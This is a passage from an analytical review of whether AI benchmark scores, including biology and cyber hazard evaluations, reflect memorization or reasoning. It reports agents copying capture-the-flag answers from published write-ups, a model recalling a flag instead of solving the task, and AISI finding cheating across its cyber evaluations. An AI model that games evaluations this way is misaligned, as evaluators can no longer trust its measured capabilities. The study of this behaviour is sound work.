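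The models had never seen the new items, so memorized answers can't explain these results, and patterns in the wording explain them better. New questions in an old style can therefore rule out recall of the answers without showing that a model reasons. One person labelled most of the new items, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Many perturbation tests assume that a model's performance on memorized material drops suddenly as the material is altered. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) calls this the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis and illustrates it with GPT-4o completing increasingly corrupted texts. The model's performance falls abruptly on a Shakespeare poem it has memorized and gradually on a recent BBC article that it can't have seen in training.

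Grandmasters' recall dropped sharply when Gobet and Waters randomized a third of the pieces on a chess board, even though the grandmasters had probably relied on patterns that many games share rather than on memory of the original positions. A sharp drop in a model's score may likewise mean that it depends on common patterns rather than that it has memorized the particular question.

### Is the new material also harder?

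All these tests have to separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues say their design can't do this completely. The random boards have less material, unusual pawn structures and more immediate threats. Mistakes also matter less in known openings, where even a random legal move loses only about 100 centipawns. The researchers argue that no one can remove these differences, because an unusual structure is what makes a position unfamiliar.

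The chess experiments lack a human baseline on the same positions, which would help. The paper instead cites an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which players had to detect a particular kind of check. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, both experts and novices became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This supports the view that people keep to the rules under unfamiliar conditions, but spotting one kind of check is much easier than choosing a legal move on a crowded random board.

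Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has a small human baseline. A program generated 100 positions from games that began with six random moves by each side, and five experienced players each tried 20 of them. They found the best move in 40% to 75% of the puzzles, while the best model scored below 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025. The new positions are therefore hard for people too, but the benchmark has no matching set of familiar positions, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty.

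Researchers who train their own model can control its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed every position with an abnormal set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the data they used to train a 270-million-parameter network to choose moves. They then tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed.

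Novelty appeared to hurt the network much less on puzzles than on ordinary positions. On puzzles, the network chose Stockfish's top move 70.5% of the time with normal sets of pieces and 67.7% with abnormal ones, a drop of about three percentage points. On ordinary positions, the figure fell from 56.3% to 30.5% when one side had too many pieces of a type. The puzzles are the fairer comparison because each has only one good move. In an ordinary position, a player with three queens may have several ways to win, so choosing a different move from Stockfish's is not always a mistake.

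The network also made legal moves at least 96% of the time on nearly every kind of unfamiliar board. On the strangest boards, which had up to 15 white knights, it still moved legally 90.2% of the time, although it picked Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. This contrasts sharply with the language models' illegal moves, but the strangest boards were easier in one respect, because the network was playing White and Black had only a king, which can't give check.

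Mészáros and colleagues also tried the network on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Its ratings in the two games were almost the same when it played people and programs on an online chess site. The researchers suggest that human players can't use their memorized openings in Chess960 either, while Stockfish searches for moves in the same way in both games. The online comparison is less controlled because they couldn't choose the opponents, but it shows how much a measured drop in performance can depend on the opponents.

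In mathematics, researchers can sometimes take the difficult part out of a question. Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers explained part of the drop on altered school problems. When they asked eight models to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. For one small model, Phi-2, the drop also disappeared, so the problem had probably been its arithmetic. For two other models, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

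A cleaner test uses tasks that take the same steps but differ in how often people write about them. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compared seven pairs of common and rare tasks. One pair used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online and most other shifts are rare, but the procedure is the same. Models did substantially better on the common version in all seven pairs.

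The reasoning model o1 narrowed the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), it scored 100% on the common version of an acronym task and 99.9% on the rare version. On the ciphers, it still did better with the common shift unless the hidden message was very predictable text. It used more tokens on the rare version of both tasks. Unfamiliarity can therefore make a reasoning model do more work even when its accuracy hardly changes, much as it slowed Reingold and Sheridan's chess players without causing more mistakes.

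## Does a gain from step-by-step thinking show that a model is reasoning?

If a model scores 60% on a test when it answers directly and 75% in reasoning mode, the extra 15 points may come from better recall, so the gain doesn't show that the test requires reasoning. People also remember more when they take their time. Someone who first says "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia may correct it to "Canberra" a moment later without deducing anything.

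Early evidence suggested that a gain from step-by-step thinking is a sign of reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones across 14 models and 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On the general exam MMLU, writing out steps made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. The study used prompts to get its models to write out steps. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and these newer models behave differently on simple factual questions.

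### Remembering more by thinking longer

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, put 2,000 short factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified and half from EntityQuestions. Reasoning mode can be turned on or off in each model, so the researchers could compare the same stored knowledge with and without it.

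They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer that a model gives only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A high k therefore separates answers that are merely unlikely from those the model is practically unable to produce. Reasoning mode raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled.

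About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified require only a single fact, so they leave nothing to work out. The gain from step-by-step thinking was no larger on the questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. If the gain came mainly from breaking problems into parts, it should have been larger on those questions, though there are too few of them for a precise comparison.

Gekhman and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, which they call a "computational buffer", a model does more calculation the more tokens it produces before answering, whatever those tokens say. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. The table shows how often a single attempt was right.

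| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning on | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than the full-length filler, so switching the mode on does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler improved the answers up to about 2,000 tokens and then made them worse.

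The second mechanism is "factual priming", in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from its reasoning, deleted any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model got the answer right again, but failed when given filler of the same length instead.

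On both question sets, such lists of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute the larger share to priming. For single attempts, however, the table suggests that filler alone accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the gain. Neither mechanism requires the model to derive an answer from premises, although the king of Nepal question is a borderline case because counting to the tenth name is a step that would work on any list.

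Priming can also lead to wrong answers, because the model may recall false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

### Stored but out of reach

Step-by-step thinking can help a model recall facts it has already stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see which facts each model had stored and which it could recall. To test storage, they gave the model the text of an article up to the fact and had it supply what came next. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in both directions. For example, one question might ask where the band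 Oasis played its first concert, and another which band first played at that club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered correctly more often than not in both directions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts with reasoning off, but only 11% to 12% with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on let models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they did not seem to have stored. If the models had mostly been deducing the answers, having stored the particular fact should have mattered less, though deduction also depends on stored facts.

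The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

Two other studies support this conclusion. Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step significantly improved their recall but not their mathematics, nearly the reverse of the 2024 pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, improved factual recall even when the model wrote no steps. A model trained to reason may therefore beat an ordinary one partly because it recalls facts better.

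Longer reasoning does not keep improving recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in its score. This does not contradict Gekhman and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning, and they note that turning reasoning on can still help.

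They also give a mathematical reason for the limit. For a given question,

I(right answer; final response) ≤ I(right answer; trained model)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, no amount of thinking can supply a stranger's birthday that the training data never revealed. When GPT-5 mini could search for information, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on a hard research benchmark from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, it gained nothing.

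Longer reasoning also made some models answer more questions. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. On a test that does not penalize wrong answers, a score may therefore rise because the model guesses more often, recalls more or reasons better.

### The same steps with different facts

Science problems usually require both facts and steps. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to separate the two with 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The problems in a pair are meant to need the same steps but different facts. One pair goes as follows:

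- **Physics:** Two moles of an ideal gas at 300 K fill 49.2 litres. What is the pressure? The solver has to recall PV = nRT and the value of R (0.0821), which gives 2 × 0.0821 × 300 ÷ 49.2, or about 1 atmosphere.
- **Chemistry:** A weak acid has a concentration C of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. What is its pH? The solver has to recall pH = −log √(KₐC), which gives about 2.9.

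In both problems, the solver recalls a formula, puts in the values and calculates. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that if reasoning mode made a model better at these steps, it should help with both problems. If it only helped the model recall one of the formulas, it should help only with that problem.

They count a gain when the reasoning version gets a problem right and the standard version gets it wrong. Let kₛ be the number of pairs with a gain only on the original problem, kₜ the number with a gain only on its partner, and k_b the number with gains on both. Their measure of how far the gains depend on knowledge is

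p_know = (kₛ + kₜ) ÷ (kₛ + kₜ + k_b)

| Reasoning version / standard version | Gain on one problem | Gains on both | p_know |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, mode on / off | 17 | 2 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mode on / off | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 77.8% |
| Total | 63 | 6 | 91.3% |

Of the 69 pairs that had a gain, 63 had it on only one problem, so p_know is 63 ÷ 69, or 91.3%. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning works mainly as "extended knowledge retrieval".

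### How high would p_know be by chance?

The 91.3% looks decisive only if p_know would otherwise be low. But a pair of problems can show two gains only if the standard version failed both and the reasoning version solved both. If the standard version already solved one, any gain on the other counts as knowledge-dependent.

Suppose a standard model fails 40% of the problems, and reasoning mode fixes a fifth of those failures by catching arithmetic errors. Each problem then has an 8% chance of a gain. If the errors are independent, the model will gain on both problems in 0.6% of pairs and on exactly one in 14.7%. That makes p_know 96%, although none of the improvement came from knowledge.

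We can do the same calculation for the real results. The 69 pairs contain 75 gains, since six pairs gained on both problems. If the gains in each comparison had fallen on problems at random, only about two pairs would have gained on both, and p_know would have been about 97%. The reported figure is lower, so if anything, gains on the two problems in a pair coincided more often than chance predicts, as we would expect from some shared improvement in the steps. But six pairs are too few to settle it, and four of them come from a comparison between two different models. Abdaljalil and colleagues accept that p_know is an upper bound, but their claim that even the lowest value is "well above chance" does not hold up.

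Turning reasoning on hardly improved the overall scores of the two models that had a switch for it. Qwen3-32B gained 21 right answers and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. One reason may be that the prompt told the models to think step by step in both modes, so the answers in standard mode also contained written steps.

The problems in a pair are not always equivalent. The acid problem takes a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem takes only multiplication and division, so a calculation error is more likely on the acid problem. In another published pair, both problems ask for a probability and need the same statistical method, although they are supposed to need different knowledge. The listed answer to both is 0.6247, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.88. A model that solves the second problem correctly gets no credit, so the pair can hardly show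 a gain on both problems. Such errors may be uncommon, since two experts checked a sample of 50 candidate pairs and mostly agreed with the language models that had screened them.

Across IsoSci and three other benchmarks, nearly a quarter of model calls returned no valid response, mostly because the answer reached the length limit. On IsoSci itself, Qwen3-32B had 88 unusable answers out of 288 with reasoning on and 86 with it off. Leaving out the unusable answers barely changes p_know for the first three comparisons, but this does little to support the measure, because random gains would also push it close to 100%.

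o3-mini's scores are oddly low, and the IsoSci software may have misread some of its answers. The model scored 36.8% on IsoSci, compared with 61.5% for the standard GPT-4o-mini, and only 60.0% on the science questions in MMLU. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% to 85% for o3-mini on science subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that exam.

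Even without these problems, the result would apply only to tasks of three to five steps and to models now well behind the best. Reasoning mode can do more than aid recall, since it greatly reduced GPT-5's illegal chess moves on boards a program had just generated.

### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues used a more direct method. They had a language model extract the general facts from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on each question, then gave those facts to a smaller model ahead of the question. If the smaller model then succeeds, it probably lacked the knowledge or access to it. If it still fails, the problem is more likely its reasoning.

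They also trained versions of the smaller models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which improved their reasoning without teaching them any science. The table shows how each model scored with facts extracted from its own reasoning, which made little difference, and with facts from DeepSeek-R1. GPQA is a graduate-level science test, and the LAB-Bench scores cover three text-only sections, including ProtocolQA.

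| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's facts | LAB-Bench, own facts | LAB-Bench, DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| With mathematics training | 39.5% | 53.5% | 30.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1% | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| With mathematics training | 36.2% | 53.8% | 34.8% | 45.6% |

On GPQA, the supplied facts added 13 to 18 points and the mathematics training 5 to 10. The training still helped when the models had the facts, so missing knowledge was not their only problem. On LAB-Bench, the facts added 8 to 11 points, while the training made almost no difference to Qwen and added at most about 3 points for Llama. So for these small models, scores on LAB-Bench, the test closest to a hazard evaluation, depended much more on having the right facts than on this kind of reasoning practice.

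Part of the gain from the mathematics training came from better retrieval. Li and colleagues extracted facts from the trained models' reasoning and tested both the trained and untrained versions on them. The untrained versions scored about as well (72.3% compared with 73.0% for Qwen on the GPQA facts). Yet when the untrained Qwen was given the extracted facts along with the questions, its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. It had stored most of the useful facts but had not retrieved them when it needed them.

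Whether that is a failure of memory or of reasoning depends partly on how we define the terms. A pupil may know that water expands when it freezes and still not think of it when asked why pipes burst in winter. Choosing the relevant fact is often the hardest part of a problem. When a stronger model supplies the facts, that choice has already been made, so the gains from supplied facts probably overstate how much knowledge the smaller models lacked.

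The lists may also give away answers. Li and colleagues report that none of the lists they inspected did. But in one of their published examples, the question asks which of four structures a treatment does not involve, and an extracted "fact" names one that it does not involve. When they mixed in facts from five other questions in the same subject, the supplied facts still helped. This makes it less likely that leaked answers explain the whole gain, but does not rule them out for particular questions.

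Li and colleagues themselves also treated a gain from more thinking as a sign of reasoning when they built a harder set of questions. They kept the 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. They then examined a sample of 80 and attributed 90% of the low-effort failures to poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The inference seems to have worked fairly well here, perhaps because 93% of the selected questions contain numbers and probably need calculation. However, the researchers judged the failures themselves, and a written answer may not show whether the model had a fact stored but failed to recall it.

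### Reading a hazard score that rises in reasoning mode

LAB-Bench scores also rise with reasoning effort. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 went from 66.6% at low effort to 74.4% at high effort, its largest gain on any of ten science benchmarks. Five other models gained between 2.3 and 4.0 points. GPT-5 may have reasoned better about the experiments or recalled more about them. The smaller models' results show that recalled facts can raise this score, but they don't show whether recall explains GPT-5's gain.

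When step-by-step thinking raises a model's score on a hazard evaluation, the gain could likewise come from reasoning or from better recall, and recall is a serious possibility. Specialist biology and chemistry are full of facts that few web pages mention, and in Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning mode helped models most in recalling such facts. A gain is better evidence of reasoning if it is concentrated in questions that require calculation, or if it persists when the model is given the relevant facts, as in the open-book tests discussed later.

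If step-by-step thinking does not raise a model's score, that does not show that the model relies on memory either. The model may already write out its steps in standard mode, as the models in IsoSci did, or its score may be too close to the maximum to improve.

The cause of the gain matters much more for new threats than for known ones, where recall alone may be enough to help someone. For known threats, the size of the gain matters more than its cause. Most users can switch reasoning on, so a score taken with it off may understate the danger, even on a test of pure recall.

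## Do cyber scores hold when the challenges are altered or new?

Many hazard evaluations in computer security use capture-the-flag challenges. The solver gets a program or system with a planted weakness and has to exploit that weakness to recover a secret string, called the flag. People have competed to solve such challenges since 1993, and developers now also give them to models, as OpenAI did in its tests of GPT-5.5.

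A computer can check a flag, but it can rarely check the answer to an open-ended question in biology or chemistry. Researchers can also rewrite a challenge and confirm that the old solution still works, or enter a model in a competition with challenges nobody has seen before.

### Solutions that anyone can read

After a competition, players often post write-ups that explain how they solved each challenge and sometimes include the flag. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, collected more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions across five years. Many benchmarks reuse challenges from past competitions, so a model may have trained on the challenge, the method and the flag.

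Ji and colleagues created 3,992 questions about techniques from about a thousand of the more detailed write-ups. Five models, the newest of them GPT-4o, did well when they could pick the right answer from a list but poorly when they had to work out which technique a situation called for. Those models are long out of date, but small models showed a similar weakness in science, where they had stored useful facts but did not retrieve them when needed.

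An agent with internet access can look up the answer. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) gave an agent web search and ran it with three models on 180 challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The agent's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 to 130 of a possible 540 solutions. The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent turned to a published solution, and in 63 of them it copied the flag directly.

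That is searching rather than recall, but the same pages could have been in the models' training data. To test for recall, Lee and colleagues told two of the models without web search to use only their own reasoning and no "pre-trained knowledge". Success fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a drop of 14 solutions out of 360, and the researchers think contamination probably explains much of the original score. This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't remove what a model has stored, and a model that followed this one would also have to give up the general knowledge that any solver needs.

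*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared 85 cryptography challenges that have official solutions online with 65 that don't, and none of the 17 models tested did better on the first group. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of the others. But posting a solution can't make a challenge harder, so the first group was probably harder to begin with, which could hide a benefit from recall. Players may also have posted their own write-ups for the challenges that lack official solutions.

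### Recalled flags and remembered methods

Another way to look for recall is to trace where each flag came from. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 public challenges, and the models recovered 1,056 flags. The researchers then used language models to find where the flag first appeared in the record of each run and whether the agent had carried out an attack before that. People reviewed the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

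The agent had carried out an attack in 72.9% of cases, and in another 10.9% it had worked out the flag by reasoning alone. In the remaining 16.2%, or 171 flags, it had done neither. Most of those flags were exposed where the agent came across them, which is a fault in the challenge and not a sign of memory. Only 17 came from recall or an outside source, and the reviewers classified nine of them as recalled. In one of these runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, remarked that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the flag anyway.

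Security researchers checked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without an attack.

So models seldom recite flags, even on public challenges. The audit can't show how often they remember methods, because it counts an agent as having executed an attack even if the agent recalled the method from a write-up. The theoretical physics problems had the same limitation, since many could be solved with existing methods even though their answers were new.

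### Twenty-four versions of each challenge

Researchers at Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, altered the challenges instead. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes their tool, Evolve-CTF, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. The planted weakness and the basic way to exploit it stay the same. This is like rewording a school mathematics problem without changing its meaning, but here a program can run a known solution to check that nothing important has changed.

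They started with 16 challenges written in Python. Fourteen came from InterCode, a benchmark based on a competition for school pupils, and two from Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level challenges. The tool turned each challenge into 24 versions, including the original. It could replace the names in the program, add four kinds of redundant material, heavily disguise the whole program, or combine these changes.

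The researchers tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They ran four of the models a second time with more reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration tried every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. In each run, the model could execute commands, write programs and submit up to three flags, within a limit of 200,000 tokens.

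The table shows the average success rate across all the challenges and configurations.

| Change to the program | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| One kind of redundant material (four versions each) | 88.5% to 97.0% | 81.2% to 96.1% |
| All four kinds together | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Heavy disguise, alone or after additions (six versions each) | 22.9% to 28.8% | 23.6% to 27.4% |

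Renaming alone made almost no difference, and success stayed above 80% with any single kind of addition. A model that depended on recognizing the exact text of a published program should have done much worse. Meaningful names are also a strong clue to what code does, so the models must have been following the code itself to a considerable extent.

This does not rule out every kind of recall, because the flag was the same in all 24 versions and a model that had memorized it could have submitted it without reading the program. But heavy disguise mattered a great deal, and it should have mattered little if models were submitting a memorized flag.

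Three of the 16 challenges inflate the scores under heavy disguise because they require little more than running the supplied program. Models nearly always solved these three, however the researchers changed the code. If we assume they always did, the three challenges add almost 19 percentage points to every figure in the table, and success on the other 13 is between 5% and 12% under heavy disguise. Memorized flags can therefore explain few of the successes on the original versions, unless the models recognized a challenge only by its code. This is consistent with an audit that covered the same two benchmarks, in which Milner and colleagues found nine recalled flags.

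Remembered methods are harder to rule out. A model that has read many write-ups can recognize a familiar type of weakness under new names and apply the usual solution. Nwadike and colleagues would call this comprehension, and it still works when the problem is paraphrased. Unlike the hard edits to competition mathematics, the versions in a family all share one solution, so they don't test whether a model can cope when the usual method fails.

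### Why the disguised versions are harder

The low scores under heavy disguise could mean that models rely on familiar-looking code, but the disguise also adds work. It hides the program's text, so the solver has to undo it before seeing the original problem. Golikov and colleagues faced the same difficulty with scrambled mathematics problems, where a wrong answer might reflect trouble reading the question.

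The failed runs suggest that added work was a large part of the cause. The model ran out of tokens in 97.9% of them and submitted three wrong flags in only 1.1%. If models had been confidently applying a remembered solution that no longer fitted, we would expect more wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues also describe two runs in which the same model tried to undo the disguise on the same challenge. In one, it succeeded quickly and then found the flag fairly easily. In the other, a mistake in its first attempt led it to use so many tokens that it ran out before it could finish.

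A higher token limit might have changed the result. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 250 times the limit here, when it tested models on its own harder challenges in April 2026. It has since reported that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and how difficult a task it can solve. Honarvar and colleagues accept that some failed runs might have succeeded with more tokens, but point out that the disguise would still have made the models work harder.

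The combined additions are a less extreme case. Honarvar and colleagues limited the amount of each kind so that the combined version would be about as long as a version with only one. Success still fell to 64.0%, perhaps because the additions could be nested inside one another, making the code harder to follow. Models ran almost twice as many commands on these versions as on the originals, many of them to search for the relevant parts. People would presumably slow down too, but nobody gave the 24 versions to human solvers, so we don't know how much a competent person's success rate would fall.

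More reasoning made little difference. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly lowered the relative scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and barely affected Kimi K2. The models could already work through a challenge over many steps, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence of whether they were relying on memory.

The choice of challenges also limits what the study can show. Of the 38 candidates with Python solutions, strong models from 2025 could reliably solve 19 of the 20 from InterCode but only 2 of the 18 from Cybench. Honarvar and colleagues kept only the solvable ones, since making an unsolved challenge harder would teach them nothing, and then dropped several more for technical reasons. Most of the remaining challenges were easy, and models may have solved some of them because the solutions were in their training data. The results therefore show that models can handle altered versions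 of problems they could already solve reliably, but not how they would do on problems near the limit of their ability.

### Competitions still in progress

Live competitions protect better against recall because their challenges are new and nobody has posted solutions yet. Lee and colleagues entered two agents, each running on three models, in five online competitions in 2025. To avoid disturbing the contests, they had all the agents share a single team account, which submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge.

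| Model | Reused challenges, 2017–2023 | Live competitions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |

Every model did less than half as well on the live challenges. Contamination would explain this, but so would harder challenges. Players' ratings of the competitions suggest that the two sets were broadly comparable, though each rating covers a whole event and is only a rough guide to its individual problems. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive and say they can't separate the two causes. The counts are also small, since the percentages imply that each model-agent pair solved between 9 and 17 of about 176 live challenges.

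Newer agents do far better in live events. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that agents can now reliably solve most standard problems, even in the category where they struggled longest. They do well where a large body of public research exists, but still struggle with new mathematics and with logic invented for a single challenge. The limits of what they can solve keep shifting, because each difficult design becomes easier once write-ups about it enter the training data.

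Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, saw a similar pattern in a benchmark that gives partial credit. Their best agent completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. It did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required unusual discoveries and a long series of adjustments.

An agent can't recall the solution to a new challenge, but the challenge may contain a weakness that hundreds of write-ups explain. Agents do better on well-documented types of challenge, as we would expect if they draw on remembered methods. But unusual challenges may just be harder for everyone. Comparing agents with human teams on the same challenges would help to tell these explanations apart.

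### Tests built by a government institute

AISI builds its own challenges instead of relying on public ones. According to The Decoder, its collection has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and two security firms helped create the advanced ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

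Later that month, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview's score was more than four points lower than the one AISI had published earlier, so small differences between models on this test mean little.

Tasks that an institute writes for itself are much less likely to have public write-ups. However, AISI does not state in its evaluation of Mythos Preview whether it has kept all the tasks private or wrote them after the model's training ended. The evidence that the tasks were new to the model is therefore weaker than for a live competition, where the dates show whether the challenges were new.

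AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole sequence, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulation is better evidence of problem solving than a single short challenge because even a model that knows how to do each step still has to choose among them, react to what it finds and recover from mistakes. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

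Private tests do not prevent every shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful runs even when no solution could have been published.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In all the tests so far, someone planted a weakness on purpose and knew at least one way to exploit it. If nobody knew about a vulnerability before a model found it, then nobody planted it and there is no write-up of it. Security researchers call this a zero-day, because the software's makers have had no days to fix it.

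The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to look for this ability in GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's FrontierCyber test, which gives the model goals to achieve on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular can verify whether the model achieves each goal, but it doesn't plant a flaw or design a route for the model to find. Astra achieved the goal in 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

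| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" tasks than on the "medium" ones, so the predictions did not reliably match what models find difficult. Average success also rose sharply on Irregular's test of longer, multi-stage attacks, from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. The difference was smaller on a set of 22 short, well-defined tasks. Sol already averaged 94% and 85% in two of the set's three areas, which left Astra little room to improve there.

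The total of 86 is not a count of new discoveries, because some tasks may be solvable through a flaw that is already public, and a model could recall a published description of it. The stronger evidence is that Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, in widely used software and on mobile devices. Irregular reproduced one of them in the latest version of the product at the time and is reporting all of them to the people responsible. Irregular does not explain how it checked that nobody else had found them first. Still, a serious flaw in the current version of a widely used product is unlikely to have a public write-up that a model could have memorized.

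Irregular reports that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one of the cases it describes, Irregular had switched off a normally active protection, so the flaw alone would not have given an attacker full control. OpenAI's September safety overview claimed more broadly that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The two organizations may have used different targets, tools or ideas of what counts as well protected.

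A model can find a new flaw without inventing a new kind of attack. Programmers repeat similar mistakes, and a model that has read thousands of reports about one type of mistake may recognize it in code that nobody has examined closely, much as a human specialist would. The model must then confirm that the flaw is real and work out how to exploit it in that particular system, steps that no stored report describes. Success is evidence of transfer, which an unaltered public challenge can't provide. The discovery also matters for risk whether or not the idea behind the attack is original, because the software's users have no fix until someone finds and reports the flaw.

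## What can training data and a model's internal activity reveal?

A developer who controls a model's training can find out whether a score depends on particular text by leaving that text out. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, which also produced the corrected versions of WMDP. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from an ordinary mix of web pages and scientific text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents on dual-use biology, which could serve either good or harmful purposes.

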